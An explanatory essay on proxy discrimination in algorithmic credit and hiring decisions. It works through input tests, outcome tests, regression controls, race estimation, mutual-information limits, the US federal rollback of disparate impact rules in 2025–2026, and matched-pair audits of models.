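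HUD received 45,758 comments. In one, Upturn (2019), a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, pointed out that a model can have serious discriminatory effects without using any close proxy. According to HUD's final rule (2020), other commenters objected that inputs which look neutral separately can indicate group membership when combined, and that a system might learn to create its own proxies.

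The final 2020 rule left out the algorithm defences. HUD had concluded that they would probably have been "unnecessarily broad", and that it was premature to address algorithms more directly. It replaced them with a defence based on results, which a lender could use without showing that its inputs were not proxies. New America's *HUD's New Rule Paves the Way for Rampant Algorithmic Discrimination* objected that the replacement still covered algorithms and would make it very hard for victims to bring a case. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the rule before it took effect (HUD, 2023).

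### How weak signals add up

The commenters' point about combinations is easy to check with arithmetic. Suppose half of a lender's applicants belong to group A and half to group B. The lender knows yes-or-no facts about each applicant, such as whether they own a car or pay by direct debit. Each fact is true of 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B, so a guess at an applicant's group based on a single fact will be right 60 per cent of the time. Each fact's correlation with group is only 0.2, so an auditor who flagged every input with a correlation above 0.3 would flag none of them.

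Now suppose that someone counts how many of the facts are true of an applicant, and guesses group A if more than half are. If the facts are independent of one another within each group, the guesses improve quickly:

| Number of facts | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 51 | 93% |
| 101 | 98% |

Real facts about people overlap, so accuracy would rise more slowly than this. But real data usually include a few strong signals, and a learning algorithm can give those more weight. Deleting some inputs doesn't help much. If the lender has 51 facts and deletes ten, its guesses are still right about 90 per cent of the time.

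Inputs can even reveal race perfectly together when none of them correlates with race separately. Suppose our bank stops recording zip codes and asks only whether applicants live in the suburbs or the city centre, and whether they live north or south of the river. Say w1 is the northern suburb, b1 the southern suburb, w2 the southern part of the centre and b2 the northern part. The suburbs, the centre, the north and the south then each contain 100 white applicants and 100 Black ones, so an auditor who checks each question separately will find zero correlation with race. But the two answers together identify the zip code, and with it the applicant's race. The bank could keep using the inferred rule by approving applicants from the northern suburb and the southern part of the centre.

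### What a simulated lender did without race

In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), the law professor Gillis argues that lawyers' habit of scrutinising inputs comes from an older kind of lending, and that it creates a myth of colour-blindness when lenders use machine learning. Gillis supports this with a simulated lender that uses data from real mortgage applications in the Boston area. The data don't record who later defaulted, so the simulation assigns defaults based on which applications lenders rejected, at rates that match published statistics.

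In an early run of this exercise, the lender had data on 2,000 applicants, with about 50 variables for each. It trained a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, and used it to predict default for 2,000 new applicants. The predicted risks differed between white, Black and Hispanic applicants. When the lender retrained the model without race, most of the difference remained. When it also dropped the ten variables most closely correlated with race, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

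The simulation is good evidence that excluding race will not equalise outcomes, but weaker evidence that the model was reconstructing race. In the simulated world, race had no effect on default beyond what the other variables already captured. Including race could therefore add little to the model's predictions, so it isn't surprising that removing it changed so little. The remaining difference in outcomes could have come from real differences in income and debt between the groups. The simulation doesn't meet Prince and Schwarcz's condition for unintentional proxy discrimination, because the lender had nothing to gain from reconstructing race.

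Another part of the exercise shows why banning a particular proxy may achieve little. The lender drew ten samples from the same population and fitted a lasso to each. A lasso is a form of regression that keeps the variables most useful for prediction and drops the rest. Its selection from more than eighty variables changed a great deal from one sample to the next, although the predictions looked much alike in the samples compared. When many variables carry overlapping information, which of them gets the weight depends largely on chance. If a regulator bans the variable that a bank's model relies on, the retrained model may rely on another that carries much of the same information.

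Excluding race from a model can even widen a gap between racial groups. Suppose two people have each repaid ten loans, but one borrowed only from banks and the other took half from finance companies that the credit score ignores. The second person's score reflects only five repaid loans. If Black borrowers use finance companies more often, a model with access to race could learn to rely less on the score when assessing them, while a model without it would have to treat the score as equally informative for everyone. But a US lender that made this correction would be setting terms by race, which disparate treatment law forbids.

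Gillis also warns that excluding a broad range of inputs can entrench existing disadvantage. Someone with no conventional credit history may need a lender to consider newer kinds of data, and a rule that allows only traditional variables would keep that person from getting credit. Gillis wants regulators to test the results of algorithms instead, and called HUD's 2019 proposal "confused and contradictory".

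### The case for screening inputs

Still, some inputs are more suspect than others. In *Algorithmic Accountability*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues propose a way to find the bad ones, based on the Supreme Court case *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977). A prison system wanted guards who were strong enough for the job. Instead of measuring strength, it set a minimum height and weight, which excluded many women. The Court accepted that strength could be a legitimate requirement, but rejected the height and weight rules because the prison system had not shown how closely they related to the strength the job required.

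Bartlett and colleagues turn this reasoning into a statistical procedure, the input accountability test. The analyst first confirms that the employer may legitimately select for the target, here strength. The analyst then splits the input into a part that varies with the target and a leftover part that does not. The input fails if the leftover part is correlated with the protected characteristic.

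Suppose people who can lift 60 kilograms average 170 centimetres in height, but the men among them average 174 and the women 164. The leftover in height is then plus 4 centimetres for the men and minus 6 for the women, although they are equally strong. Height fails the test because a minimum height would turn away women who could do the job. A direct test of lifting could pass, even if far fewer women than men met the standard, as long as its errors did not depend on sex.

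Redlining is unacceptable for the same reason. A lender that treats everyone in a minority neighbourhood as a poor risk penalises the residents who would repay, and Bartlett and colleagues' test is designed to detect that error. Under HUD's proposed defence, showing that neighbourhood predicts default, as it may well do, would have largely satisfied the requirements. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, a later presentation of the work, applies the test to credit and concludes that firms could work with the results.

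The procedure needs a good measure of the target, which is often missing. A lender sees who defaults only among the people it lent to. The measure may also be biased. Bartlett and colleagues mention an algorithm from the insurer UnitedHealth that used the cost of care to judge how sick patients were. Black patients had historically incurred lower costs than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. An input could pass a test against cost and still be unfair to sick people. In very large data sets, almost any leftover correlation will be statistically significant, so someone has to decide how much is too much. The team also lists interactions between inputs as a difficulty. Our bank's questions about suburbs and the river would both pass if the analyst tested them one at a time, because neither correlates with race on its own.

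Input rules are most convincing when a model has few variables and people chose them by hand. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) reports that Earnest Operations, a student loan company, agreed in July 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The settlement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes Earnest's model for refinancing student loans as a scorecard whose variables and weights people had selected. Until September 2017, one variable was the "cohort default rate", the average rate at which borrowers from a given college default. The state alleged that using this variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised in approvals and loan terms. Earnest denied breaking the law, and no court ruled on the allegations.

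Judging borrowers by their college's default rate has the same flaw as judging them by a redlined address, because it penalizes a reliable borrower for the record of other people who went there. Earnest agreed to use neither the default rate nor school rank in future. Banning only the default rate might have achieved little if school rank carried much of the same information. The state also complained that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact, and the settlement requires the company to do fair lending tests every year.

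### Taking race out of a police report

Removing clues to race from a written document is harder than deleting columns from a loan application, because the clues may be anywhere in the text. A 2022 California law requires prosecutors to make their initial charging decision from a police report stripped of explicit mentions of race or ethnicity, people's names, and skin colour or complexion. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) measured how well a reader could still guess the arrested person's race from the redacted reports.

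The team had a stake in the answer because it built bc2, a redaction tool that at least half of California's prosecutors' offices use. The tool supported race-blind review of at least 119,030 cases in 2025. It uses a language model to find the details the law covers, and also removes some it doesn't cover, including addresses, neighbourhoods, businesses, hairstyles and eye colour.

For the guessing test, Walia and colleagues took 1,445 police reports from 36 states, each about a single arrested person and recording that person's race. They used another language model, Grok 4.3, to look for many kinds of clue, such as places, clothing, vehicles, religious practices and ways of speaking. It scored each kind from 0 to 100 for how strongly it suggested that the person was not white. The team then trained a simple statistical model to predict race from the scores, and retrained it without the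 scores for the kinds of clue that a given redaction should remove.

The measure of success was the chance that the model would rank a report about a non-white person above a report about a white person from the same county. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Information available | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| The full report | 0.821 |
| What remains after the redactions California requires | 0.702 |
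| What remains after bc2's redactions | 0.627 |
| Only county demographics, the alleged offence and structural features of the report | 0.529 |

The last row is a baseline, because prosecutors must know which county they work in and what the person is accused of. Above that baseline, the legally required redactions leave about 59 per cent of the original signal and bc2 leaves about a third. Walia and colleagues calculate that bc2 removes 43.1 per cent of the signal that remains after California's required redactions, and they suggest that the state should also require redaction of locations.

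These figures assume the redaction works perfectly. In 6.7 per cent of reports in a separate sample, bc2 missed at least one detail it was meant to remove. Some clues also stay in on purpose. For example, a victim's words may suggest someone's race through dialect, but the team thinks prosecutors should usually see those words unaltered because they are evidence.

The study measured proxy capacity, not proxy use, so it does not show whether prosecutors act on what they could guess. Walia and colleagues also suggest that prosecutors in some places might assume every redacted person belongs to a disadvantaged group and treat them all more harshly.

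A developer who filters a language model's prompts is in much the same position as California. Removing a job applicant's name and sex from a prompt leaves the address, hobbies, writing style and college, from which models can infer race. The bank's model learns only from the bank's own records, but a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text which colleges and neighbourhoods are associated with which groups. It may therefore be able to identify an applicant's race even if the developer never collected any data on race.

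The developer could instead try to filter the training data so that the model never learns these associations. But even if the developer deleted every sentence that states a college's racial make-up, a model could work it out by combining news stories, alumni lists and histories. Filtering prompts removes facts about a particular person, while filtering training data removes the general knowledge needed to interpret those facts. Either filter would be enough if it caught everything, but that is hard to achieve with both.

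### What a clean set of inputs proves

An input test can give a guarantee only if the inputs, taken together, carry no information about the forbidden consideration. If they carry none, no calculation can extract any. However complicated the model is, nothing it computes can be a proxy, and its decisions cannot depend on the forbidden consideration. This would rule out even the masked rule.

A similar limit applies when the inputs carry a little information about group. Suppose two groups are the same size, and the best possible guesser, using all of the inputs, identifies people's group correctly with probability *p*. Then no rule that uses only those inputs can produce a gap in approval rates of more than 2*p* − 1. To see why, suppose we use the bank's decisions as guesses, with "group A" for everyone it approves and "group B" for everyone it refuses. If group A's approval rate is higher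 by a gap *g*, these guesses are right with probability (1 + *g*)/2. That can't be higher than *p*, because no guesser using those inputs can do better than *p*. So if the best guesser is right 60 per cent of the time, the gap can't exceed 20 percentage points. At 93 per cent, as with the 51 weak signals, it could be as large as 86 points.

Nobody can be sure of having found the best guesser. Walia and colleagues also tried to predict race with a different kind of model, trained on full, unredacted reports that had each been converted into a list of 256 numbers. It scored only 0.673, while their main method scored 0.821 with full information. The team thinks it had too few reports for the second method to learn much. An auditor who had tried only that method would have badly underestimated how much the reports reveal. A successful guess proves that the information is there, but an auditor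 may fail to find it just because they need more data or a better model.

The guarantee also covers only the population that the auditor studied, and obtaining it means giving up useful information. If our bank knew only how interested each applicant was in a loan, it could not lend by race under any rule, because interest in a loan does not vary by zip code. But the bank would also lose what zip codes reveal about repayment. Most lenders will want to keep inputs that carry some information about race, and an input test cannot show whether their models use that information.

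## What do unequal outcomes prove?

When the inputs don't settle the question, an investigator can use an outcome test, which compares approval rates across groups without examining the model or the bank's intentions. US disparate impact law starts from this comparison. A claimant can win without proving why a lender or employer chose a criterion if the criterion harms a protected group and the decision-maker can't justify it.

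### How a claim works without proof of motive

The doctrine comes from a dispute at a power station in North Carolina. Until federal law banned job discrimination in 1965, Duke Power hired Black workers only into its labour department, where every job paid less than any job in the other departments. The company required a high school diploma from new staff in those other departments, and it added two aptitude tests on the day the ban took effect. In the 1960 census, 34 per cent of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of its Black men.

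In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required diplomas and tests, although the lower courts had not found that it adopted these requirements in order to discriminate. White employees hired before the requirements existed did the same jobs well without diplomas, and the company had never studied whether the diploma or the tests measured ability to do the work.

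In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Court added that workers can win even against a job-related test if they show that another selection method would serve the employer as well with less racial effect. The Court said this would be evidence that the employer was using its test as a pretext for discrimination. Congress wrote a version of this sequence into employment law in 1991.

To see how the sequence works, suppose our bank adopts a new rule, the repayment rule. The bank now approves everyone with a clean repayment record and considers nothing else. Of its 200 white applicants, 160 have a clean record, and of its 200 Black applicants, 80 do.

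1. The claimant shows that a practice causes a disparity. The bank approves 80 per cent of white applicants and 40 per cent of Black applicants because of the repayment requirement.
2. The bank justifies the practice by showing that people with clean records are much more likely to repay.
3. The claimant offers a less discriminatory alternative. Perhaps the bank could count rent that people paid on time, and would then approve 160 white and 120 Black applicants with no more defaults. If the bank could do this and refuses, it loses.

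At no point does a judge have to decide whether the bank cares about race.

The Supreme Court extended this approach to housing by five votes to four in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas non-profit had complained about how Texas distributed tax credits for low-income housing. Officials had approved credits for 49.7 per cent of proposed units in areas that were less than 10 per cent white, but only 37.4 per cent in areas that were at least 90 per cent white. Justice Kennedy wrote that disparate-impact liability helps to counteract "unconscious prejudices and disguised animus" that are hard to prove as disparate treatment.

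The Court also set limits on such claims, which the law firm Nixon Peabody's note *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) describes as safeguards against abuse. A claimant who shows a gap in the figures must also identify a policy and show that it caused the gap. When the case returned to the trial court, the non-profit could not do this and lost.

Causation is especially hard to establish with trained models. Swisher points out in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* that if an algorithm uses a hundred features, a disparity may come from how they interact rather than from any single one. Since 1991, employment law has partly addressed this problem by letting claimants challenge a whole selection process if its parts can't be separated.

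### How large a gap counts

In 1978 the federal agencies that enforce employment law adopted the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for the first step. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Under the bank's repayment rule, the ratio is 40 divided by 80, or 0.5, well below 0.8. The alternative that counts rent would also be below the threshold, at 0.75, but the claimant could still win the case by pointing to it.

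The ratio doesn't reflect how many people applied. If an employer hires five of ten white applicants and three of ten Black applicants, the ratio is 0.6, but a difference of two people could easily be luck. If it hires 6,000 of 10,000 white applicants and 5,000 of 10,000 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.83, which passes, but chance would almost never produce a gap that size, so courts also look at statistical significance.

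The answer can also depend on whether one counts approvals or refusals. A lender that approves 98 per cent of one group and 94 per cent of another has a comfortable approval ratio of 0.96, but it refuses the second group three times as often as the first.

Even with these refinements, the bank's masked rule passes the test, because it sorts applicants by race but balances the totals to give a ratio of 1. The repayment rule fails badly, although the bank never considers race or anything computed to stand in for it. An investigator who used the four-fifths rule to detect reliance on race would be wrong about both.

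### Comparing applicants who are otherwise alike

The obvious remedy is to compare applicants who differ in race but are alike in everything that should matter. Analysts usually do this with regression, which fits an equation that predicts the decision from race and other facts, called controls. The coefficient on race estimates the gap between otherwise similar people. For the repayment rule, a regression on race alone gives a gap of 40 percentage points. Adding repayment record as a control reduces the gap to zero, because the bank treats everyone with the same record alike.

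The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston did a well-known study of this kind on mortgage applications from 1990. Lenders had refused 28 per cent of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10 per cent of white ones. Controlling for credit history, debts, income and other facts about the applicant and the property reduced the gap from 18 percentage points to about 8. Critics have argued that the remaining gap reflects errors in the data or facts the researchers left out, and no regression can rule out every such possibility.

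In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), a dispute over the pay of Black farm advisers in North Carolina, the Supreme Court held that a regression can be good evidence even if it omits some factors that affect pay. Omitting a factor usually makes the regression less persuasive, but not inadmissible.

Adding controls can be just as misleading as leaving them out. Suppose an analyst studies the bank's inferred rule, under which everyone in w1 and w2 gets a loan, and controls for zip code. Everyone in a given zip code is of the same race, so the analyst can't compare applicants of different races within a zip code and will find no separate effect of race. The bank could then present redlining as a neutral policy about neighbourhoods. Controlling for missed payments can cause a milder version of the same problem. If earlier lenders charged Black borrowers more, some of those borrowers will have missed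 payments for that reason, so the control removes part of the effect of past discrimination from the result.

Whether a control is legitimate depends on what the analyst wants to know. To find out whether a lender applied its own policy evenly, the analyst should control for every factor the policy uses, including zip code. To find out whether the policy itself causes unjustified harm, the analyst should control only for factors the lender can justify. A lender and a claimant may therefore run the same regression with different controls and disagree about whether a factor is a proxy, which they cannot determine from the regression.

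Controlling for the right variable may still not expose the masked rule. Suppose the analyst correctly guesses that interest in a loan matters and adds it to the equation. An ordinary regression estimates a single racial gap for all levels of interest. The masked rule favours white applicants by 100 points when interest is high and Black applicants by 100 points when interest is low, so the two gaps average out and the estimate is again zero. The analyst will detect the discrimination only if the regression also allows the effect of race to vary with interest.

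### Estimating race from a name and an address

All of these comparisons require knowing each applicant's race. US mortgage lenders have to record it, but federal rules generally bar lenders from asking about it for car loans, credit cards and most other credit. Regulators have therefore estimated it, often with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which the RAND Corporation developed for health data.

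The method starts with census figures on the racial makeup of people with the applicant's surname, then adjusts them for the applicant's address. Suppose, for simplicity, that 40 per cent of people with the surname are Black and the other 60 per cent are white, and that a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Multiplying 0.4 by 3 and 0.6 by 1 gives 1.2 and 0.6, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 1.2 out of 1.8, or 67 per cent. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group.

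In 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department used estimates like these in a case against Ally, a car lender that agreed to pay $98 million. Ally set an interest rate based on each borrower's credit risk and let car dealers add a markup. The agencies alleged that Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers paid larger markups.

Mistakes in estimating race can distort the result in either direction. Take two neighbourhoods with 100 applicants each. In the first, 80 are Black and 20 are white, and in the second the numbers are reversed. An analyst who doesn't know anyone's race treats everyone in the first neighbourhood as Black and everyone in the second as white.

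| What the lender does | True gap in approvals | Gap the analyst finds |
|---|---|---|
| Approves 40% in the first neighbourhood and 80% in the second, whatever the applicant's race | 24 points | 40 points |
| Approves 40% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants, wherever they live | 40 points | 24 points |

The analyst overstates the gap when the lender decides by address and understates it when the lender decides by race. Real estimates also use surnames, and they use probabilities instead of single labels. This reduces the error, but the estimates are still least reliable for distinguishing a lender that responds to neighbourhood from one that responds to race, which is what an investigator most needs them for.

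A regulator that does this also uses a proxy for race, though to check decisions rather than make them. Lenders test themselves in the same way. During the consultation on the 2026 credit rule, some asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still do so. The Bureau declined to put an answer in the regulation, saying the guidance would have to be too detailed.

### A legal limit measured in bits

Swisher wants legislators to replace arguments about individual proxies with a measurement of the whole system. The 2026 proposal would presume that a classification is discriminatory if it has too much mutual information with a protected characteristic. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Here the two things are an applicant's race, *x*, and the decision, *y*:

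*I* = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ]

The formula compares how often each combination of race and decision occurs with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated. With two groups of equal size and a yes-or-no decision, the result ranges from 0 bits, when the decision reveals nothing about race, to 1 bit, when it reveals race completely.

In Swisher's example, a hiring model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. Recommended white applicants make up 40 per cent of all applicants, compared with the 25 per cent expected if race and recommendation were unrelated. Applying this comparison to all four combinations of race and recommendation gives mutual information of about 0.278 bits. Swisher suggests 0.1 bits as a possible limit. Under that limit, a court would presume that the model discriminates by proxy, and whoever deployed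 it would have to justify it.

The bank's rules show what such a limit would catch:

| Rule | White applicants approved (of 200) | Black applicants approved (of 200) | Four-fifths ratio | Mutual information | Does race, or a stand-in for it, decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 200 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | Yes |
| Inferred | 200 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | Yes |
| Unrelated | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 bits | No |
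| Masked | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 bits | Yes |
| Repayment | 160 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.125 bits | No |

The masked rule scores zero because each combination of race and decision makes up exactly a quarter of the applicants. The repayment rule scores over the limit. Swisher's test makes the same two mistakes as the four-fifths rule. This is unavoidable for yes-or-no decisions because both tests start from the approval rates and group sizes. If two groups have the same approval rate, the ratio is 1 and the mutual information is 0.

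The suggested limit is also more lenient than it may look. If the bank approved 60 per cent of white applicants and 40 per cent of Black applicants, it would fail the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.67, but the mutual information would be only 0.03 bits.

Swisher's measure does better with scores. Suppose a bank gives every white applicant a credit score of 600, half of its Black applicants 500, and the other half 700. Both groups have the same average and the correlation between race and score is zero, but anyone who sees a score can tell the applicant's race, and the mutual information is a full bit. Swisher is right that an ordinary correlation can miss a relationship like this. Claimants who use the measure also don't have to find the one feature that caused a disparity.

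An investigator could expose the masked rule by measuring mutual information separately among applicants with high and low interest in a loan, since it would be 1 bit in each group, but would again have to know which feature to split by. Swisher argues that the legal test should be whether the categories a decision-maker produces are entangled with a protected characteristic, rather than whether the decision-maker "used" one. But the bank can discriminate against every Black applicant who wants a loan and still produce categories that are not entangled with race at all.

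### Washington abandons the effects test

While Swisher was proposing a stronger outcome test, the federal government was abandoning its existing one. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it US policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". As quoted by HUD, the order says that the law guarantees equal opportunity, not equal outcomes, and that disparate impact creates a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination" wherever outcomes differ. The claim about a presumption poorly describes the doctrine after 2015. The repayment rule would attract a claim, but the bank could answer it by showing that repayment records predict repayment. The Dallas non-profit lost because it couldn't show what had caused the gap.

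Agencies then changed their rules. The Justice Department went first, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, with a final rule published on 9 December 2025 that rescinded the disparate impact provisions in its Title VI regulations. Title VI is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers programmes with federal funding. Private claimants had been unable to sue under such provisions since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so the rule mainly ended the department's own enforcement. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports that the Transportation Department announced a similar step in June 2026, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) describes one by the Education Department in July.

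In January 2026, HUD proposed deleting its disparate impact regulations for housing. It argued that courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, that case law has changed since HUD wrote the regulations, and that judges should therefore settle the matter. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2026) objected that HUD was following the executive order, not a change in the law. The California Civil Rights Department (2026) cited Kennedy's words about disguised animus and argued that state and local enforcers depend on disparate impact to combat such animus. The proposal was still pending in August 2026, according to *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*, a note by the law firm Husch Blackwell. According to the same note, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices car dealers and many non-bank lenders, said in a policy statement of 7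 August that it would bring no more disparate impact cases.

The CFPB went further than HUD. Its credit rule of 22 April 2026, in force since 21 July, deletes the "effects test" that had been in the regulations since 1977 and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for one.

The Bureau argues mainly from the statutes' wording. The employment and housing statutes forbid actions that "otherwise adversely affect" someone's status as an employee or "otherwise make unavailable" a home, and the Supreme Court read such phrases as referring to effects. The credit statute only forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. Opponents replied that the Court had also allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act's section on mortgages, even though that section has no such phrase either. The Bureau answered that this section contains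 an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal, and that the credit statute has no similar exemption.

Opponents had better support in the statute's history. A 1976 Senate report says that courts and agencies may look at the effects of a creditor's practices, and cites *Griggs* as a guide. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* adds that regulators and courts had agreed on this reading for about 50 years. The Bureau considers a committee report too weak to supply what the text lacks. It also notes that few appeals courts have decided the question, and that those that did hardly examined the wording.

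The two sides also fear different mistakes. The Bureau worries that lenders will try to avoid unequal results by adjusting their policies according to race, which it thinks may be unconstitutional. It also worries that the cost of defending unequal results will discourage lenders from using AI models that could expand credit. Its opponents worry that discriminatory lenders will escape liability because intent is hard to prove, especially when the decision comes from a model. The bank's rules show that both worries have some basis. The effects test makes the repayment rule suspect, and an intent test clears the inferred rule if a training procedure produced it.

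### What remains, and what claimants now have to prove

The Supreme Court's 2015 decision still binds lower courts, so borrowers can bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act over mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. HUD cannot change that by deleting its regulations. Federal employment law also still forbids disparate impact. According to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission announced that from 30 September 2025 it would stop investigating cases based only on disparate impact, so workers have to bring those cases themselves.

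For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, much now depends on the state. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. AFSA, a lenders' trade group, reports in its *September White Paper* (2026) that Illinois and New Jersey have moved to preserve or strengthen disparate impact liability in lending, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including those in lending.

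The federal credit rule may not last. The National Fair Housing Alliance is challenging it in Washington. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group filed a second lawsuit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Even without those cases, a judge could disagree with the Bureau and hear a disparate impact claim under the statute itself.

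Where the rule does apply, a borrower has to prove disparate treatment. The Bureau kept liability for proxies only where someone "designed or applied" them with discriminatory intent, so the borrower must show both what the lender relied on and that someone intended to discriminate with it.

Husch Blackwell notes that courts still accept statistics on unequal results as evidence of intent or of an unlawful proxy. Lenders asked the Bureau to declare that statistical imbalances alone can never be enough proof, but it left that question to the courts. A judge who saw that the inferred rule approved 200 white applicants and no Black ones might well infer a discriminatory purpose, as the Supreme Court did from the map of Tuskegee. The repayment rule's figures of 80 and 40 per cent would not support that inference without evidence about how the bank chose its criterion.

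With a trained model, even proof of reliance may not be enough, because the bank can reply that nobody trained the model to sort applicants by race. The bank's position is weaker if it keeps using the model after learning of the reliance, but under *Feeney* knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it.

Claimants may also struggle to get the evidence. Swisher describes the case of Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled. He applied for more than a hundred jobs through the screening platform of Workday, a software company, and was rejected for all of them, sometimes by emails sent at two in the morning. The court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims continue. Under the new credit rule, a borrower with a similar complaint about a car loan could not rely on being able to pursue a disparate impact claim. In May 2026 the court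 refused to give Mobley the results of Workday's own bias tests, because the company's lawyers had selected the data and the tests counted as legal advice. Law firms now advise other companies to run their bias tests through lawyers too.

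## Does changing only the forbidden attribute settle the matter?

Comparing the bank's approval rates by race doesn't settle whether it discriminates, because its white and Black applicants may differ in other ways. A matched-pair test tries to remove those differences by changing only a sign of race, such as the applicant's name. American judges often define discrimination by the same kind of comparison. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corp.* (1996), quoted in Phenomenal World (2019), a federal appeals court asked whether the employer would have done the same thing if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court told judges to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

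### From testers to résumés

Fair housing groups run this test with people by sending a Black tester and a white tester to ask the same landlord about the same flats, with similar stories about income and family. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), a company near Richmond, Virginia, had allegedly told a Black tester several times that it had no vacancies, while telling a white tester that it did. The Supreme Court ruled that the Black tester could sue even if she had never intended to rent.

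Researchers who send pairs of people to test for discrimination can match them closely but never exactly. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) describes a study of car dealers in which the testers were all between 28 and 32, had average looks, wore similar "yuppie" clothes, arrived in similar rented cars and bargained from a script. Testers also know what the study is about, which may affect how they behave. And because they are expensive, studies tend to use few of them, so one badly matched pair can distort the result.

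Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided these problems by using applicants who existed only on paper. In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, clerical and similar jobs. They usually sent each employer four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly gave one applicant a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington. No employer saw the same résumé under both names, but every résumé was equally likely to carry either kind of name, so the two groups of applicants were alike on average except for their names.

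Employers called back 9.65 per cent of applicants with white names and 6.45 per cent of those with Black names. A white name helped about as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5 to nearly 11 per cent for white names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent for Black names.

### Why only the split pairs count

Suppose an investigator submits *n* pairs to a lender. The lender approves both versions in *a* pairs, only the white version in *x* pairs and only the Black version in *y* pairs. The difference in approval rates is then

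(*a* + *x*)/*n* − (*a* + *y*)/*n* = (*x* − *y*)/*n*

Pairs in which both versions of an application got the same decision add nothing to the measured difference in treatment. A lender that refuses both versions may be indifferent to race, or it may be biased but have a stronger reason to refuse this applicant. The investigator learns more by choosing borderline cases, where a small bias can change the decision.

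Few of the cases in Bertrand and Mullainathan's results by advertisement help show whether race mattered. Employers treated the two races equally in 1,166 of 1,323 cases, including 1,103 in which they called nobody. They favoured white names in 111 cases and Black names in 46. If race made no difference, each of these 157 employers would have been equally likely to favour either race. A split of 111 to 46 is more than five standard deviations from even, so chance is a very poor explanation.

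### Running the same case twice

A recruiter would notice the same résumé arriving under two names, but a model doesn't have access to the first version unless someone supplies it. An auditor can therefore rerun a case as often as necessary, changing only the words being tested. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, a single changed decision proves that those words affected it. But many language models choose their words partly at random and may give different decisions on identical files, so the auditor should also rerun unchanged files to measure how often decisions change by chance.

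The auditor should report how many decisions changed as well as the net difference between the two versions. Suppose an auditor reruns all 400 of our bank's applications, so that everyone has a white version and a Black version:

| Rule | Change only the race field | Swap w1 with b1 and w2 with b2 | Swap w1 with b2 and w2 with b1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 400 decisions change, all in favour of the white version | None change | None change |
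| Inferred | None change | 400 change, all in favour of the white version | 400 change, all in favour of the white version |
| Unrelated | None change | None change | 400 change, half in each direction |
| Masked | None change | 400 change, half in each direction | 400 change, half in each direction |

Datta and colleagues note that experiments on inputs can discover the explicit rule. But if the auditor changes only the race field, the other three rules pass, even the inferred rule, which lends only to white applicants.

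Swapping zip codes exposes the masked rule only if the auditor counts the decisions that change, because the new approvals and new denials cancel out in the difference in approval rates.

The last column shows that a badly chosen swap can make the unrelated rule look discriminatory. Moving people from w1 to b2 takes them from the suburbs to the city centre as well as from a white area to a Black one, and the unrelated rule responds to the suburbs. With four zip codes, the auditor could try every possible swap and work out what the bank is responding to, but hundreds of features produce too many combinations to try.

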